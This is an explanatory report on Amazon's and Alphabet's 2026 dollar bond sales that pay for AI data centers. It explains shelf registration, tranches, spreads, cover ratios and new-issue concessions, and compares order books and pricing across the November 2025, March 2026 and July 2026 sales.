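# Alphabet's and Amazon's $25 billion bond offerings of 2026 for AI infrastructure

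## The two sales and how a large bond is sold

Amazon and Alphabet, the parent company of Google, each borrowed $25 billion in 2026 by selling bonds in US dollars, Amazon on 7 July and Alphabet on 6 August. A bond is a loan divided into tradable pieces. The borrower pays the buyers interest for a set number of years and then repays the face value, which is the amount stated on the bond. Both companies are hyperscalers, meaning they build and run very large data centers, and both were spending more on data centers and AI chips than their operations brought in.

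Neither sale tied the money to a particular building. Alphabet's law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, wrote in *Alphabet in $25 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) that the proceeds were for "general corporate purposes", which might include repaying older debt. Amazon explained what it means by the same phrase when it announced another deal in December. Its list, reported in Morningstar's *Amazon Proposes $13 Billion Debt Offering* (2026), included debt repayment, acquisitions, working capital and capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers, servers and chips. This broad wording leaves the company free to spend the money as it chooses, and it means that a buyer has a claim on the company as a whole, not on any one data center.

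The link to AI therefore rests on the two companies' budgets, since nobody can trace bond money to particular servers. Amazon expected about $220 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*, and said that the growth in its spending on property and equipment largely reflected AI. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026) reported that Alphabet had spent $132 billion on capital projects by the end of September, more than double the figure for the same months of 2025. A company that spends more than it earns must cover the difference with loans, new shares or savings, and at both companies that difference came from spending on AI infrastructure.

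Neither company appears to have sold dollar bonds in October 2026, although some accounts place both sales in that month. Alphabet's own total for its dollar notes in the first nine months of the year, $45 billion, includes the August sale, and when the company returned to the bond market on 2 November, it borrowed in euros (Kitson, 2026, *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow*). Amazon returned to dollar investors on 1 December with $13 billion of convertible bonds. Unlike the bonds it sold in July, these give holders the right to swap them for shares at a fixed price. That right has value, so Amazon could offer interest of only 0.75% a year.

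The wrong date may have arisen because the year's total borrowing drew wide notice in October. On 6 October an AFP report in The Straits Times, *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026), put the technology sector's borrowing since January at around $500 billion. Three days later, Baird-Remba's *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (2026) reported that the supply of bonds was straining investors' portfolios. By 27 October, total corporate bond sales had passed the record set during the pandemic, according to Ehsan's *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (2026).

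### Registration and the lead banks

A company must register bonds with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, before selling them to the American public. Preparing a full registration for every sale would take weeks, so large companies use a shelf registration. They file one general document, on the SEC's Form S-3, covering securities they may sell over the next three years, and then sell bonds "off the shelf" when conditions suit them. For each sale, they add only a short supplement with the terms.

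Alphabet (2026), for example, reported in a May filing that it had sold its spring European and Canadian notes under a Form S-3 registration and issued them under an indenture, the contract that sets out what the company owes its noteholders. "Note" is another word for a bond. Alphabet's lawyers call the August notes "senior", which means that in a bankruptcy their holders would be paid before any subordinated lenders. The two summer sales were also registered offerings. Amazon sold its convertible bonds only to institutional investors in a private offering, which avoids registration but excludes the general public.

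With the shelf in place, the company picks banks to act as underwriters. They buy the notes from the company at an agreed price and sell them to investors, for a fee that is usually below 1% of the amount. The banks commit themselves only once they have investors' orders, so they are seldom left with notes that nobody wants. A handful of lead banks represents the whole group. Alphabet's lead banks in August were Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. The underwriters have their own lawyers, and Davis Polk advised Amazon's in July. The firm's *Amazon.com $25 billion notes offering* gives a full list of Amazon's notes.

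The lead banks advise the borrower on when to sell, which maturities to offer and what opening price to set. Credit-rating agencies grade the new notes for the risk that the borrower will fail to pay. A grade of BBB- or better from S&P or Fitch, or Baa3 or better from Moody's, makes a bond investment grade. Many insurers and funds have rules that limit how much lower-rated debt they can buy, and a borrower could hardly raise $25 billion in a day without these buyers.

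Little of this preparation happens in public, but some details of Amazon's first sterling bond sale, in September, were reported as it took place. On 8 September a memo from one of the banks listed maturities of three, six, 12 and 19 years, according to Business Standard's *Amazon hires banks for first sterling bond sale to fund AI expansion* (2026). The amount became public a day later. It was £4.25 billion, more than the market had first expected, according to KSL's *Amazon will raise $5.8 billion in first sterling bond sale*. A borrower can leave the size open until it has seen the orders, and can then use strong demand to borrow more, pay a lower interest rate, or do some of both.

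The public part of a dollar bond sale usually takes one working day. The banks announce the sale in the morning and set the final terms in the afternoon. This speed reduces the risk that the market will turn against the borrower mid-sale, but it gives investors only hours to make room in their portfolios for a very large bond. The credit strategists in Baird-Remba's report also complained that AI borrowers gave poor warning of their plans. Alphabet partly addressed this complaint in August by telling investors, through its dealers, that it meant to sell in the US market twice a year, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up* (2026).

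### Tranches, coupons and yields

Banks divide a $25 billion bond sale into tranches, each with its own maturity and interest rate. Amazon's sale had eight tranches and Alphabet's had ten, with the longest in each maturing in 40 years. Different maturities suit different buyers. A company treasurer investing spare cash wants it back in two or three years, while a life insurer or pension fund wants bonds that last for decades because it has payments to make that far ahead. Selling to all of them at once lets the borrower raise more money than any one group could supply and spread its repayments over many years.

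Most tranches are fixed-rate notes, which pay the same interest every year until they mature. The coupon is that yearly interest as a percentage of face value, so a $1,000 note with a 5% coupon pays $50 a year, normally in two equal payments. A floating-rate note pays a short-term market rate plus a fixed margin, and the payment changes every few months as the market rate moves. For dollar notes, that rate is usually the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government bonds. Floating-rate notes tend to be short, and both companies' mature in two or three years. They shift the risk of rising rates from the buyer to the borrower.

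A buyer's return depends on the price as well as the coupon, because a note can sell for more or less than its face value. If a note with one year left has a face value of $100 and a 5% coupon, somebody who buys it for $98 receives $105 at the end of the year, a gain of $7, or about 7.1%. The yield is this yearly return at the price paid, assuming the buyer holds the note to maturity. Price and yield always move in opposite directions. In a new sale, the coupon and yield start out almost equal, because the banks usually set the coupon at or slightly below the yield and make up any difference with a small discount in the price.

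When bankers and investors negotiate over a new bond, they talk mostly about the spread, which is the gap between the bond's yield and the yield on a US government bond, or Treasury, of similar maturity. (The US government issues nothing longer than 30 years, so a 40-year corporate bond is compared with the 30-year Treasury.) Lenders regard the US government as the safest borrower in dollars, and the spread is the extra yield they demand for the risk that another borrower will default and for the difficulty of selling a corporate bond quickly. Treasury yields change from minute to minute for reasons unrelated to Amazon or Alphabet, and negotiating over the spread lets both sides ignore those changes until the last moment. The market quotes spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a spread of 1.30 percentage points is 130 basis points.

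### From first price talk to final spread

On the morning of the sale, the lead banks send out the first price talk, an opening spread for each tranche. Investors reply with orders, which the banks enter in the order book, the running total of bids. If the book fills quickly, the banks lower the spread one or more times, which bankers call tightening, and ask investors whether they still want to buy.

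In a hypothetical sale, a company offers $1 billion of 40-year notes when the Treasury yield is 5.00%. The banks open at a spread of 1.55 percentage points over that yield and finish at 1.30. For simplicity, the coupon equals the notes' yield.

| | At the first price talk | At the final spread |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury yield | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| Spread | 1.55 points | 1.30 points |
| Yield on the new notes | 6.55% | 6.30% |
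| Interest per year | $65.5 million | $63.0 million |
| Interest over 40 years | $2.62 billion | $2.52 billion |

The quarter of a point saves the company $2.5 million a year, or $100 million over the life of the notes. Most of that saving lies far in the future, so it is worth about $36 million on the day of the sale when discounted at the notes' own yield of 6.30%. This example uses the spreads on Alphabet's longest bond in August, which opened at 1.55 points and settled at 1.30, according to The Next Web.

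How far the banks can lower the spread depends on the book. Investors and newspapers measure demand by the cover ratio, which is the orders divided by the amount on sale. Suppose the book for the invented notes reaches $4 billion while the price talk is still at 1.55 points, a cover ratio of 4. Some investors ordered on the condition that the spread stay above 1.40 points. When the banks cut it to 1.30, those orders drop out, leaving $2.5 billion and a cover ratio of 2.5 at the spread the company actually pays. News reports often give the higher ratio because it comes out first and is more striking.

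Even the $2.5 billion overstates how much investors want to own. With orders of $2.5 billion for $1 billion of notes, the average buyer receives 40% of its bid. A fund manager who expects this and wants $40 million of the notes will ask for $100 million. If every manager does the same, investors want exactly $1 billion in total, and there is no surplus demand despite a cover ratio of 2.5.

Padding an order is risky, which limits the practice somewhat. If other bidders stay away, the manager who asked for $100 million gets the full $100 million. The banks also know their customers and do not have to divide the notes strictly in proportion to orders. They can favor investors who tend to hold what they buy over those who bid for everything and sell the next day. Managers will therefore pad most when they are confident that many others will bid, so a sale widely expected to be popular will look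 more popular than it is.

In the two summer sales, orders peaked at $62 billion for Amazon's notes, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Zawya's *Amazon aims to raise $25bln from bond sale*, and at about $115 billion for Alphabet's. That makes cover ratios of roughly 2.5 and 4.6. Because both figures are peaks, they are comparable, and the large gap probably reflects a warmer reception for Alphabet's sale in August. But Alphabet's peak does not mean that investors would have lent it another $90 billion at the final price.

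### The new-issue concession

The new-issue concession is a better test of demand. It is the extra yield a borrower offers on a new bond over its comparable existing bonds. Investors can buy the old bonds instead, so the new one has to offer more, especially when the issue is large. If the company in the invented example has an older long bond trading at a spread of 1.25 points, the final spread of 1.30 points includes a concession of five basis points. That costs the company $500,000 a year, or $20 million over 40 years.

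The company paid $100 million less than it would have at the first price talk, but $20 million more than it would have at the spread on its existing debt. The second figure is more informative about the market, because the banks choose the opening spread. They deliberately set it high to draw in early orders, and a full book then lets them tighten it. In the example, the first talk was 30 basis points above the older bond, and nobody expected the company to pay that much. A report that a spread "tightened by 25 basis points" may mean that investors were eager, or only that the banks started with a higher spread.

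The Next Web took Alphabet's sale as a case of a rich company having to pay extra to borrow, because the new notes offered higher yields than some of its outstanding bonds. That extra payment, the concession, is only the small part of the longest bond's 1.30-point spread over Treasuries that exceeds the spread on Alphabet's older debt. Alphabet would have paid most of the 1.30 points in any case. The concession is hard to measure exactly because a company rarely has an old bond with just the right maturity, and an old bond with a low coupon trades well below face value, which makes it a slightly different product.

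Concessions vary with market sentiment and with how much more debt investors expect. A buyer who expects the same company back in six months with another $25 billion has a reason to hold out for more yield now. By late September, investors were bidding cautiously for new bonds from AI-related companies and keenly for those from banks and industrial firms, according to the Reuters report *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). All of these borrowers had high credit ratings, so fear of default is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A fund that already holds a lot of one kind of debt wants a higher yield to take more, even when the borrower is sound.

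### Pricing, settlement and trading

Late in the day the banks close the book and set the final spread. They add it to the Treasury yield at an agreed time to determine the yield, coupon and price of each tranche. The company and the underwriters sign their agreement, the banks tell each investor how much it will get, and the company files the terms with the SEC. Neither side can change the price after that, so if Treasury yields jump the next morning, the new owners of the notes bear the loss.

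Investors pay for the notes and receive them a few days after pricing, at settlement, also called closing. Alphabet priced its notes on Thursday 6 August and scheduled the closing for Monday 10 August, two business days later. Sources may give different dates for the same sale partly because of this gap. The pricing date is more informative because it identifies the market conditions in which the company borrowed, so this report uses it for both sales (7 July and 6 August).

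Trading begins almost as soon as the banks have allocated the notes, and the first few days show whether the banks priced them well. If the spread narrows at once, the company could have borrowed more cheaply. If it widens, the buyers overpaid and will be warier at the next sale. After those first days, the price follows general interest rates and investors' opinion of the borrower.

One of Alphabet's older dollar notes, which has a coupon of 4.1% and matures in 2031, was trading at about 95.43% of face value on 2 November 2026, according to Kitson. At that price a buyer earns a little over 5% a year from the coupon and the gain when Alphabet repays the full face value. The note trades below face value partly because the new notes Alphabet sold in August, due in the same year, have a coupon of 4.875%, so buyers want a discount on the older note to make up for its lower coupon.

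The fall in price doesn't by itself show whether investors had come to think less of Alphabet, because a rise in Treasury yields would lower the price, as would a wider spread. Separating the two causes requires a comparison with a Treasury of the same maturity. The fall doesn't change what Alphabet pays on the old note, whose coupon stays at 4.1% until 2031. But Alphabet would pay more the next time it borrows, because investors start from the yield on its existing bonds when deciding what yield to ask for on new ones.

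## The dollar sales of February and March 2026

Alphabet sold $20 billion of dollar notes on 9 February, and Amazon sold $37 billion on 10 March. In the same weeks, Alphabet also borrowed in Swiss francs and sterling, including a 100-year sterling bond, and Amazon borrowed in euros. The dollar notes were the natural comparison for investors considering the July and August notes, because they came from the same borrowers, in the same currency, only a few months earlier.

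The run of borrowing had begun in early November 2025, when Alphabet sold $17.5 billion of dollar notes in eight tranches, the longest due in 2075. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $17.5 Billion Offering and €6.5 Billion Offering* (2025), this was only the fifth time Alphabet had raised money in the capital markets since it became Google's parent company in 2015. Amazon followed on 17 November with $15 billion in six tranches, its first dollar bond sale since 2022.

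Investors lent to the two companies at almost the same interest rates. Amazon's *Pricing Term Sheet* lists coupons of 4.1% on the notes due in 2030 and 5.45% on those due in 2055, and Alphabet's notes due in those years have the same coupons. On the ten-year notes, Amazon pays 4.65% and Alphabet pays 4.7%. The similar coupons suggest that investors saw little difference in risk, though Treasury yields may have moved a little in the two weeks between the sales.

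Banks took in about $80 billion of early orders for Amazon's November notes, but investors withdrew roughly half of that as the banks lowered the spread, according to Hoffman and Laniyan in *US IG Wrap*, a market report from the data firm 9fin. The remaining $40 billion or so was 2.7 times the amount on sale. One banker told 9fin that investors drop out more readily with a borrower like Amazon because they expect another deal the next year. An investor was already complaining that companies this strong gave no warning of a sale.

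### Alphabet's February notes

Alphabet returned to the bond market less than a week after telling investors that its capital expenditure could reach $185 billion in 2026, double the 2025 figure. The market expected it to sell $15 billion of bonds, but it sold $20 billion in seven fixed-rate tranches, its largest dollar sale up to then. The amounts and coupons below come from Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026), and the spreads come from MNI's *PIPELINE* (2026), a running list of new bond sales. The last column is each amount multiplied by its coupon.

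| Due | Amount | Coupon | Spread over Treasuries | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $2.5 billion | 3.700% | 0.27 points | $92.5 million |
| 2031 | $3 billion | 4.100% | 0.43 points | $123 million |
| 2033 | $3 billion | 4.400% | 0.53 points | $132 million |
| 2036 | $4.25 billion | 4.800% | 0.63 points | $204 million |
| 2046 | $1.5 billion | 5.500% | 0.75 points | $82.5 million |
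| 2056 | $4 billion | 5.650% | 0.83 points | $226 million |
| 2066 | $1.75 billion | 5.750% | 0.95 points | $100.6 million |

The yields were probably the same as the coupons or a few hundredths of a percentage point higher. Until the first notes mature in 2029, Alphabet pays about $961 million a year in interest on the $20 billion, an average of 4.8%. The spreads account for only about $123 million of that. The rest is roughly what the US government would have paid to borrow the same sums for the same periods, so a general rise in interest rates could easily cost Alphabet more than a fall in its standing with lenders.

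The spread rises with each maturity, from three years to 40. Buyers of the 2029 notes have to judge only whether Alphabet will be financially sound in three years, which almost nobody doubted, while buyers of the 40-year notes are exposed to whatever happens to internet search, advertising and AI until 2066. Long notes also lose more value when spreads widen, because their owners earn the old, lower yield for longer.

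The banks initially marketed Alphabet's 40-year notes at about 1.20 percentage points over Treasuries and finally priced them at 0.95, according to Mexico Business News' *Alphabet Secures US$20 Billion in AI-Focused Bond Deal*. The quarter-point cut saves Alphabet about $4.4 million a year on that tranche. The banks could make the cut because orders for the seven tranches peaked at more than $100 billion, as Martin and Vossos reported in *Alphabet taps sterling, Swiss franc markets in mega debt deal* (2026). Those orders were about five times the amount sold.

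The final order book for Alphabet's February sale was probably smaller. A chart in *Corporate Credit Notably Resilient to Formidable Structural Headwinds* (2026), a note from the Japanese bank MUFG, ranks the nine largest final order books for investment-grade dollar bonds, the smallest of which was $101 billion. Alphabet's sale isn't among them, so its final book was presumably $101 billion or less.

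Investors accepted weak legal protection as well as a thin spread. Most investment-grade indentures include a change-of-control covenant, which typically lets bondholders sell their bonds back to the company at slightly more than face value if someone takes it over. Alphabet's notes have no such covenant, as Anthony Canales of the research firm Covenant Review pointed out in Reuters' *Alphabet bonds' lack of guardrails highlights investor confidence* (2026). Canales thought investors accepted its absence because they saw little chance of needing it with a company so large.

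Julia Khandoshko, who runs the brokerage Mind Money, worried more that other companies would seek the same terms once a famous borrower had obtained them. Canales expected smaller and lower-rated technology companies to meet resistance if they tried. The lack of a change-of-control covenant probably matters little to holders of Alphabet's own notes. The value of those notes is more likely to be hurt by Alphabet borrowing a great deal more, which such a covenant would not prevent.

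### Why Amazon went back to borrowing

Amazon borrowed heavily in the 2010s to expand, then spent several years paying down that debt. *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026), from IFR, a trade magazine for bankers, gives two reasons why the company returned to heavy borrowing. Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, more than any other hyperscaler, on data centers, its own chips and training its Nova AI model. It had also agreed to invest as much as $50 billion in OpenAI, which competes with Amazon in AI and is a major customer of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). IFR expected the two commitments together to make Amazon's free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) negative.

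Some of the money from the March bond sale was for buying a stake in another company, although news reports usually describe the sale as borrowing for data centers.

Amazon's operations brought in $148.5 billion of cash in the 12 months to the end of March, 30% more than a year earlier, but its free cash flow fell from $25.9 billion to $1.2 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Amazon's $25 billion 'surprise' bond sale dangled extra yield*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, explained the drop to analysts in April. AWS has to pay for land, power, buildings, chips and servers between six months and two years before it can profit from them. The faster AWS grows, the more cash it needs up front, and while growth keeps accelerating, the income from older data centers won't catch up with the cost of new ones.

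By IFR's count, Amazon's borrowings rose from $58 billion at the end of October 2025 to $122 billion after the March sale. The November notes and the March notes in both currencies total nearly $69 billion, slightly more than the $64 billion increase, and Amazon may have repaid older debt in between.

### Amazon's March notes

Amazon sold its bonds in a difficult week for the market. The United States had been at war with Iran since around the start of March, and on Monday 9 March, with oil prices up 30%, no company sold a new investment-grade bond in the US market. Then President Trump hinted that the war would end soon, and markets in Asia and Europe steadied overnight. Amazon announced its sale at about 7:30 on Tuesday morning in New York. It sold the dollar bonds first and left the euro notes for Wednesday, because the banks thought a strong American sale would help the euro sale.

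Other companies had been waiting too. Eleven investment-grade borrowers, including Amazon, sold bonds that Tuesday. The industrial group Honeywell sold $16 billion. The day's total of $66 billion was the highest on record, according to MUFG. The previous record of $52 billion was set in 2013, when the telephone company Verizon sold $49 billion of bonds in a single offering.

The banks first told investors to expect $25 billion to $30 billion of Amazon notes, according to a Bloomberg report in Treasury & Risk, a magazine for corporate finance staff. Amazon sold $37 billion. Only three corporate bond sales in dollars had been larger, and all three had paid for acquisitions. The underwriters earned $84.7 million on the dollar notes, or about 0.23% of the amount sold.

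The sale had 11 tranches. Two were floating-rate notes, due in 2028 and 2029, and nine had fixed rates. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) files to sell corporate debt* recorded the first price talk on the fixed-rate notes:

| Maturity | Due in March of | Opening spread over Treasuries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2028 | 0.55 points |
| 3 years | 2029 | 0.65 points |
| 5 years | 2031 | 0.80 points |
| 7 years | 2033 | 0.90 points |
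| 10 years | 2036 | 1.00 point |
| 20 years | 2046 | 1.20 points |
| 30 years | 2056 | 1.30 points |
| 40 years | 2066 | 1.45 points |
| 50 years | 2076 | 1.55 points |

These figures are the banks' opening offers, and Amazon paid less. Its 50-year notes finished at 1.30 points, a quarter of a point below the opening offer. Alphabet's banks had made the same cut on its 40-year notes a month earlier. If Amazon's 40-year notes came down by about as much, they ended near 1.20 points, compared with 0.95 for Alphabet's.

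Reports give three different totals for demand. The $126 billion reported on the day covers only the dollar notes. Azhar, reporting for Reuters, cited a source who called it peak demand for the bonds in the US. IFR's figure of $158 billion includes the euro notes. MUFG put the final book for the dollar notes at $119 billion, the largest ever for a corporate bond, just ahead of the $116 billion that Meta had once drawn. Orders in the final book were 3.2 times the amount sold, the same ratio Bank of America used in July when it compared Amazon's next dollar sale with this one.

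The final order book is more impressive than the record suggests, because so few investors dropped out. In November, investors had withdrawn about half of the orders by the time the banks finished lowering the spread. In March they withdrew only about 6%, even though the banks cut the spread on the longest notes by a quarter of a percentage point. One reason may be that the banks set generous opening spreads for a market that had been shut the day before, so even the final spreads looked attractive.

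Investors may also have been looking for somewhere safe. Slawomir Soroczynski of Crown Agents Investment Management told Bloomberg that a highly profitable company offered an alternative to Treasuries, whose value was at risk from inflation and the growing US deficit. Robert Tipp, a bond strategist at PGIM, argued that companies now had a clearer interest than governments in protecting their credit. If they were right, the war may have helped Amazon find buyers even as it raised its borrowing costs. Soroczynski also warned against reading the sale as a sign of demand for corporate bonds in general, since few borrowers are as strong as Amazon.

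### Five times against three

Orders peaked at about five times the size of Alphabet's sale and 3.4 times the size of Amazon's. The average for US investment-grade sales over the year to that point was about 4.1 times, according to Bloomberg data.

Much of the gap in cover ratios comes from how much each company sold. Investors ordered more of Amazon's notes than Alphabet's, but Amazon was selling nearly twice as many. If Amazon had sold only $25 billion, the bottom of its first range, the same $126 billion of orders would have given a cover ratio of about 5. Selling more in response to strong demand lowers the ratio, and Alphabet also did this when it raised its sale from $15 billion to $20 billion.

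The difference in spreads is harder to explain by size alone. On the 40-year notes, the only maturity for which both opening spreads are known, Amazon's banks started with a spread a quarter of a percentage point wider than Alphabet's. The two companies had paid nearly identical coupons in November, so investors are unlikely to have decided by March that Amazon was much the riskier borrower. The war accounts for some of the difference, and the quantity of notes that buyers had to absorb on a record day probably does too. Buyers may also have wanted a wider spread because Amazon had the largest spending plan in the industry and could be expected to sell more notes.

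### How much more investors expected

Analysts expected the borrowing to continue. In January, Tom Curcurro of Bank of America forecast that the five hyperscalers would issue more than $300 billion of new debt in 2026. The bank had counted $121 billion of US corporate bonds from them in 2025. Morgan Stanley, which used a broader count, expected $400 billion, up from $165 billion. In November 2025, Hoffman and Laniyan had cited a projection of $1.5 trillion of investment-grade bonds for AI over five years, or about $300 billion a year.

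Bankers saw the March sale as confirming forecasts of heavy borrowing by the hyperscalers. John Servidea, who helps run J.P. Morgan's investment-grade bond business, told IFR that the companies' public borrowing for the year could reach $400 billion. He thought it had lagged the forecasts until Oracle, Alphabet and Amazon sold bonds. J.P. Morgan had coordinated Amazon's sale and stood to earn fees from later ones, but strategists with no role in the sale had similar expectations. Hans Mikkelsen of TD Securities wrote on the day of the sale that he expected "more of the same" because the companies' needs were so large.

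With that much debt on the way, the companies had to avoid exhausting demand from any one group of buyers. Zachary Griffiths of the research firm CreditSights saw Amazon's 19 notes in two currencies as a sign that hyperscalers would have to sell to every kind of investor, at every maturity, to pay for their plans. Servidea said that a company that knows it will return to the bond market several times has to consider the cost of the whole series of sales.

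The higher forecasts soon looked realistic. By early July, Bank of America estimated that the hyperscalers had issued $194 billion in 2026, Gerut reported. That was more than either bank had counted for all of 2025, and almost two thirds of Curcurro's $300 billion forecast with half the year left.

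## Amazon's $25 billion sale of July 2026

Amazon returned to the dollar bond market on 7 July 2026, four months after its record sale in March. Its lead banks (Barclays, Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley) initially offered at least $25 billion of notes. *Amazon is raising at least $25 billion in a new bond sale* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that strong demand might raise the amount, but it stayed at $25 billion. Alphabet in February and Amazon in March had each sold billions more than the market first expected, so finishing at the minimum was a sign of weaker demand.

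Amazon's July sale was smaller than its March sale, which raised $37 billion from dollar notes alone and the equivalent of $53.8 billion including the euro notes, by IFR's count. The Next Web's *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn* (2026) wrongly called the July sale Amazon's largest bond sale of the year.

### The eight tranches

The sale had one floating-rate tranche and seven fixed-rate ones. The amounts and coupons below come from Davis Polk, and the spreads from Investing.com's *Amazon secures $25 billion for AI buildout as bond demand cools* (2026). The last column shows each amount multiplied by its coupon.

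| Due | Amount | Coupon | Spread | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 (floating) | $750 million | varies | 0.58 points over the overnight rate | varies |
| 2029 | $3.5 billion | 4.600% | 0.40 points over Treasuries | $161 million |
| 2031 | $4.25 billion | 4.800% | 0.55 points | $204 million |
| 2033 | $3 billion | 5.100% | 0.70 points | $153 million |
| 2036 | $4.5 billion | 5.300% | 0.80 points | $238.5 million |
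| 2046 | $2.75 billion | 6.000% | 1.00 point | $165 million |
| 2056 | $4 billion | 6.100% | 1.10 points | $244 million |
| 2066 | $2.25 billion | 6.250% | 1.25 points | $140.6 million |

Amazon pays about $1.31 billion a year in interest on the fixed-rate notes, an average rate of 5.4%. The spreads over Treasuries account for about $194 million of this. New notes usually yield the same as their coupons or slightly more, so subtracting each spread from its coupon gives rough Treasury yields for the day of about 4.2% at three years, 4.5% at ten and 5% from 20 years upwards.

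The three longest tranches make up $9 billion of the $24.25 billion of fixed-rate notes. Amazon will pay about $21.2 billion of interest over the life of the fixed-rate notes, $16.2 billion of it to holders of those three tranches. A small change in the spread therefore affects total interest much more on long notes than on three-year notes.

Amazon pays the Secured Overnight Financing Rate plus 0.58 percentage points on its floating-rate notes due in 2029, and 4.6% on its fixed-rate notes due the same year. The floating-rate notes will cost less if the overnight rate averages below about 4.02% until they mature. They total only $750 million, so a one-point change in the overnight rate changes Amazon's interest bill by $7.5 million a year.

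Amazon paid more to borrow in July 2026 than in November 2025, with coupons 0.65 to 0.70 percentage points higher on its three-, five-, ten-, 30- and 40-year notes. Its 40-year notes had a 5.55% coupon in November and a spread of about 0.85 points over Treasuries, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Sells $15 Billion in First U.S. Dollar Bonds in Three Years*. In July, the coupon was 6.25% and the spread was 1.25 points. The wider spread therefore accounted for about 0.40 points of the increase, and higher Treasury yields for the other 0.30.

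Most of that widening had happened by March. July's final spreads were 0.20 to 0.25 points below March's opening spreads at every fixed maturity from three to 40 years. During the March sale, the banks cut the opening spread on the longest notes by 0.25 points. If they cut the others by about as much, Amazon paid about the same spreads in July as in March, or at most 0.05 points more. Amazon had also sold the March notes in a difficult market, the day after the war with Iran halted new bond sales in the US.

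### How many investors stayed in the order book

Orders peaked at $62 billion, about half of what Amazon had drawn in March, according to the Bloomberg report in TTNews' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* (2026). The banks then cut the spread on the 40-year notes by 0.20 percentage points to 1.25 and narrowed the spreads on every other tranche. By the time they finished, investors had withdrawn about $21 billion of orders, leaving roughly $41 billion, according to The Next Web.

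Bank of America put the cover ratio at 2.5, down from 3.2 in March, and Gerut repeated the comparison. It probably understates the fall, because 2.5 matches the peak orders in July, while 3.2 matches the final order book in March. Peak orders in March were 3.4 times the amount sold. The table compares peak orders with peak orders and final books with final books, using the figures already given for the two earlier sales. The March spread is an estimate.

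| | November 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount sold | $15 billion | $37 billion | $25 billion |
| Peak orders | about $80 billion | $126 billion | $62 billion |
| Final orders | about $40 billion | $119 billion | about $41 billion |
| Cover ratio at the peak | 5.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Cover ratio at the end | 2.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Share of orders withdrawn | about half | 6% | about a third |
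| Final spread on 40-year notes | 0.85 points | about 1.20 points | 1.25 points |

The ratio of final orders to the amount sold halved between March and July. That ratio averaged about four for US investment-grade sales in 2026, so investors evidently had money for other borrowers.

In dollars, though, final orders for Amazon's notes were about the same in July as in November, at $41 billion and $40 billion. But Amazon had to sell $10 billion more in July, and the spread over Treasuries on its 40-year notes was almost half a percentage point wider than in November. March looks like the exception, since investors then had a great deal of money to place with a safe borrower after a bad week.

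Some of the missing orders may never have represented real demand. The average buyer received only 31% of its order in March, so a buyer that expected the same in July had reason to order three times what it wanted. Because the average buyer in July received 61%, a fund that had tripled its order got about twice as many notes as it had planned to own, and might well have sold the surplus in the next few days. Funds that noticed the weaker sentiment in time would have inflated their orders less, which would itself have made the order book smaller.

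### The extra yield

Amazon offered 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest bonds, by Bank of America's figures, presumably as a new-issue concession over its older bonds. This implies that comparable older 40-year bonds had been trading at a spread of about 1.05 percentage points, somewhat below the estimated 1.20 at which Amazon sold such notes in March. If so, March buyers had gained from the narrower spread, and the July sale erased most of that gain.

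If the concession applied to the 30-year and 40-year notes, which total $6.25 billion, it costs Amazon between $11 million and $13 million a year, or about 1% of the interest on the whole sale.

People who already owned hyperscaler bonds lost more, as spreads on those bonds widened by six to 15 basis points that day. A 30-year note that pays 6.1% and trades at face value loses about 0.8% of its price when its spread widens by six basis points, and about 2%, or four months of interest, when it widens by 15. Treasury yields also rose, which lowered prices further.

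The fall in older bonds also makes the concession look larger than it was, because part of the extra yield reflected the new market price for this kind of debt. In the morning, the new notes offered about 20 basis points more yield than Amazon's old ones. If spreads on Amazon's older bonds then widened by as much as other hyperscalers' did, that advantage had shrunk to between three and 15 basis points by the evening.

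There are no comparable figures for how the July notes traded in the following months, but a similar bond gives a rough idea. In early November, Alphabet's 4.1% notes due in 2031 yielded a little over 5%. At about that yield, Amazon's 4.8% notes due in the same year would have been worth one or two percent less than face value. Interest received since July would have covered most or all of that loss.

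### A surprise and a weak sale

Bank of America called the sale a "surprise", probably in part because Amazon had just raised a lot of money elsewhere. In June it sold C$14 billion (about $10 billion) of bonds in Canada, and days later it agreed to a $17.5 billion bank loan led by Citigroup, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Amazon takes on $17.5B in new debt*. Investors could reasonably have concluded that the company had enough cash for the summer.

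The date was also unusual. Amazon was due to report its second-quarter results in late July or early August, so buyers had to rely on accounts that ended in March, which showed free cash flow falling close to zero. Alphabet, by contrast, had sold its February notes less than a week after reporting its results and announcing its spending plans. A lender committing money for 40 years might reasonably want to wait three weeks for newer figures, or ask for more yield if it can't.

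Bank of America judged that Amazon's new notes had performed worse overall than any hyperscaler's since Meta sold $30 billion in October 2025. The bank considered more than the number of orders, because a sale can attract a very large order book and still do badly if the borrower has to offer a lot of extra yield or the notes lose value as soon as trading starts. Amazon's July sale did poorly on both orders and extra yield, and it pulled down the price of similar bonds.

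The bank nevertheless thought the pushback from investors was not very significant so far. Heavy spending by the hyperscalers was mostly expected, and demand for their debt was robust. The bank wasn't one of the four lead banks on Amazon's sale, so it didn't have a lead manager's reason to defend the deal. However, it helped lead Alphabet's sale a month later and had an interest in a healthy market.

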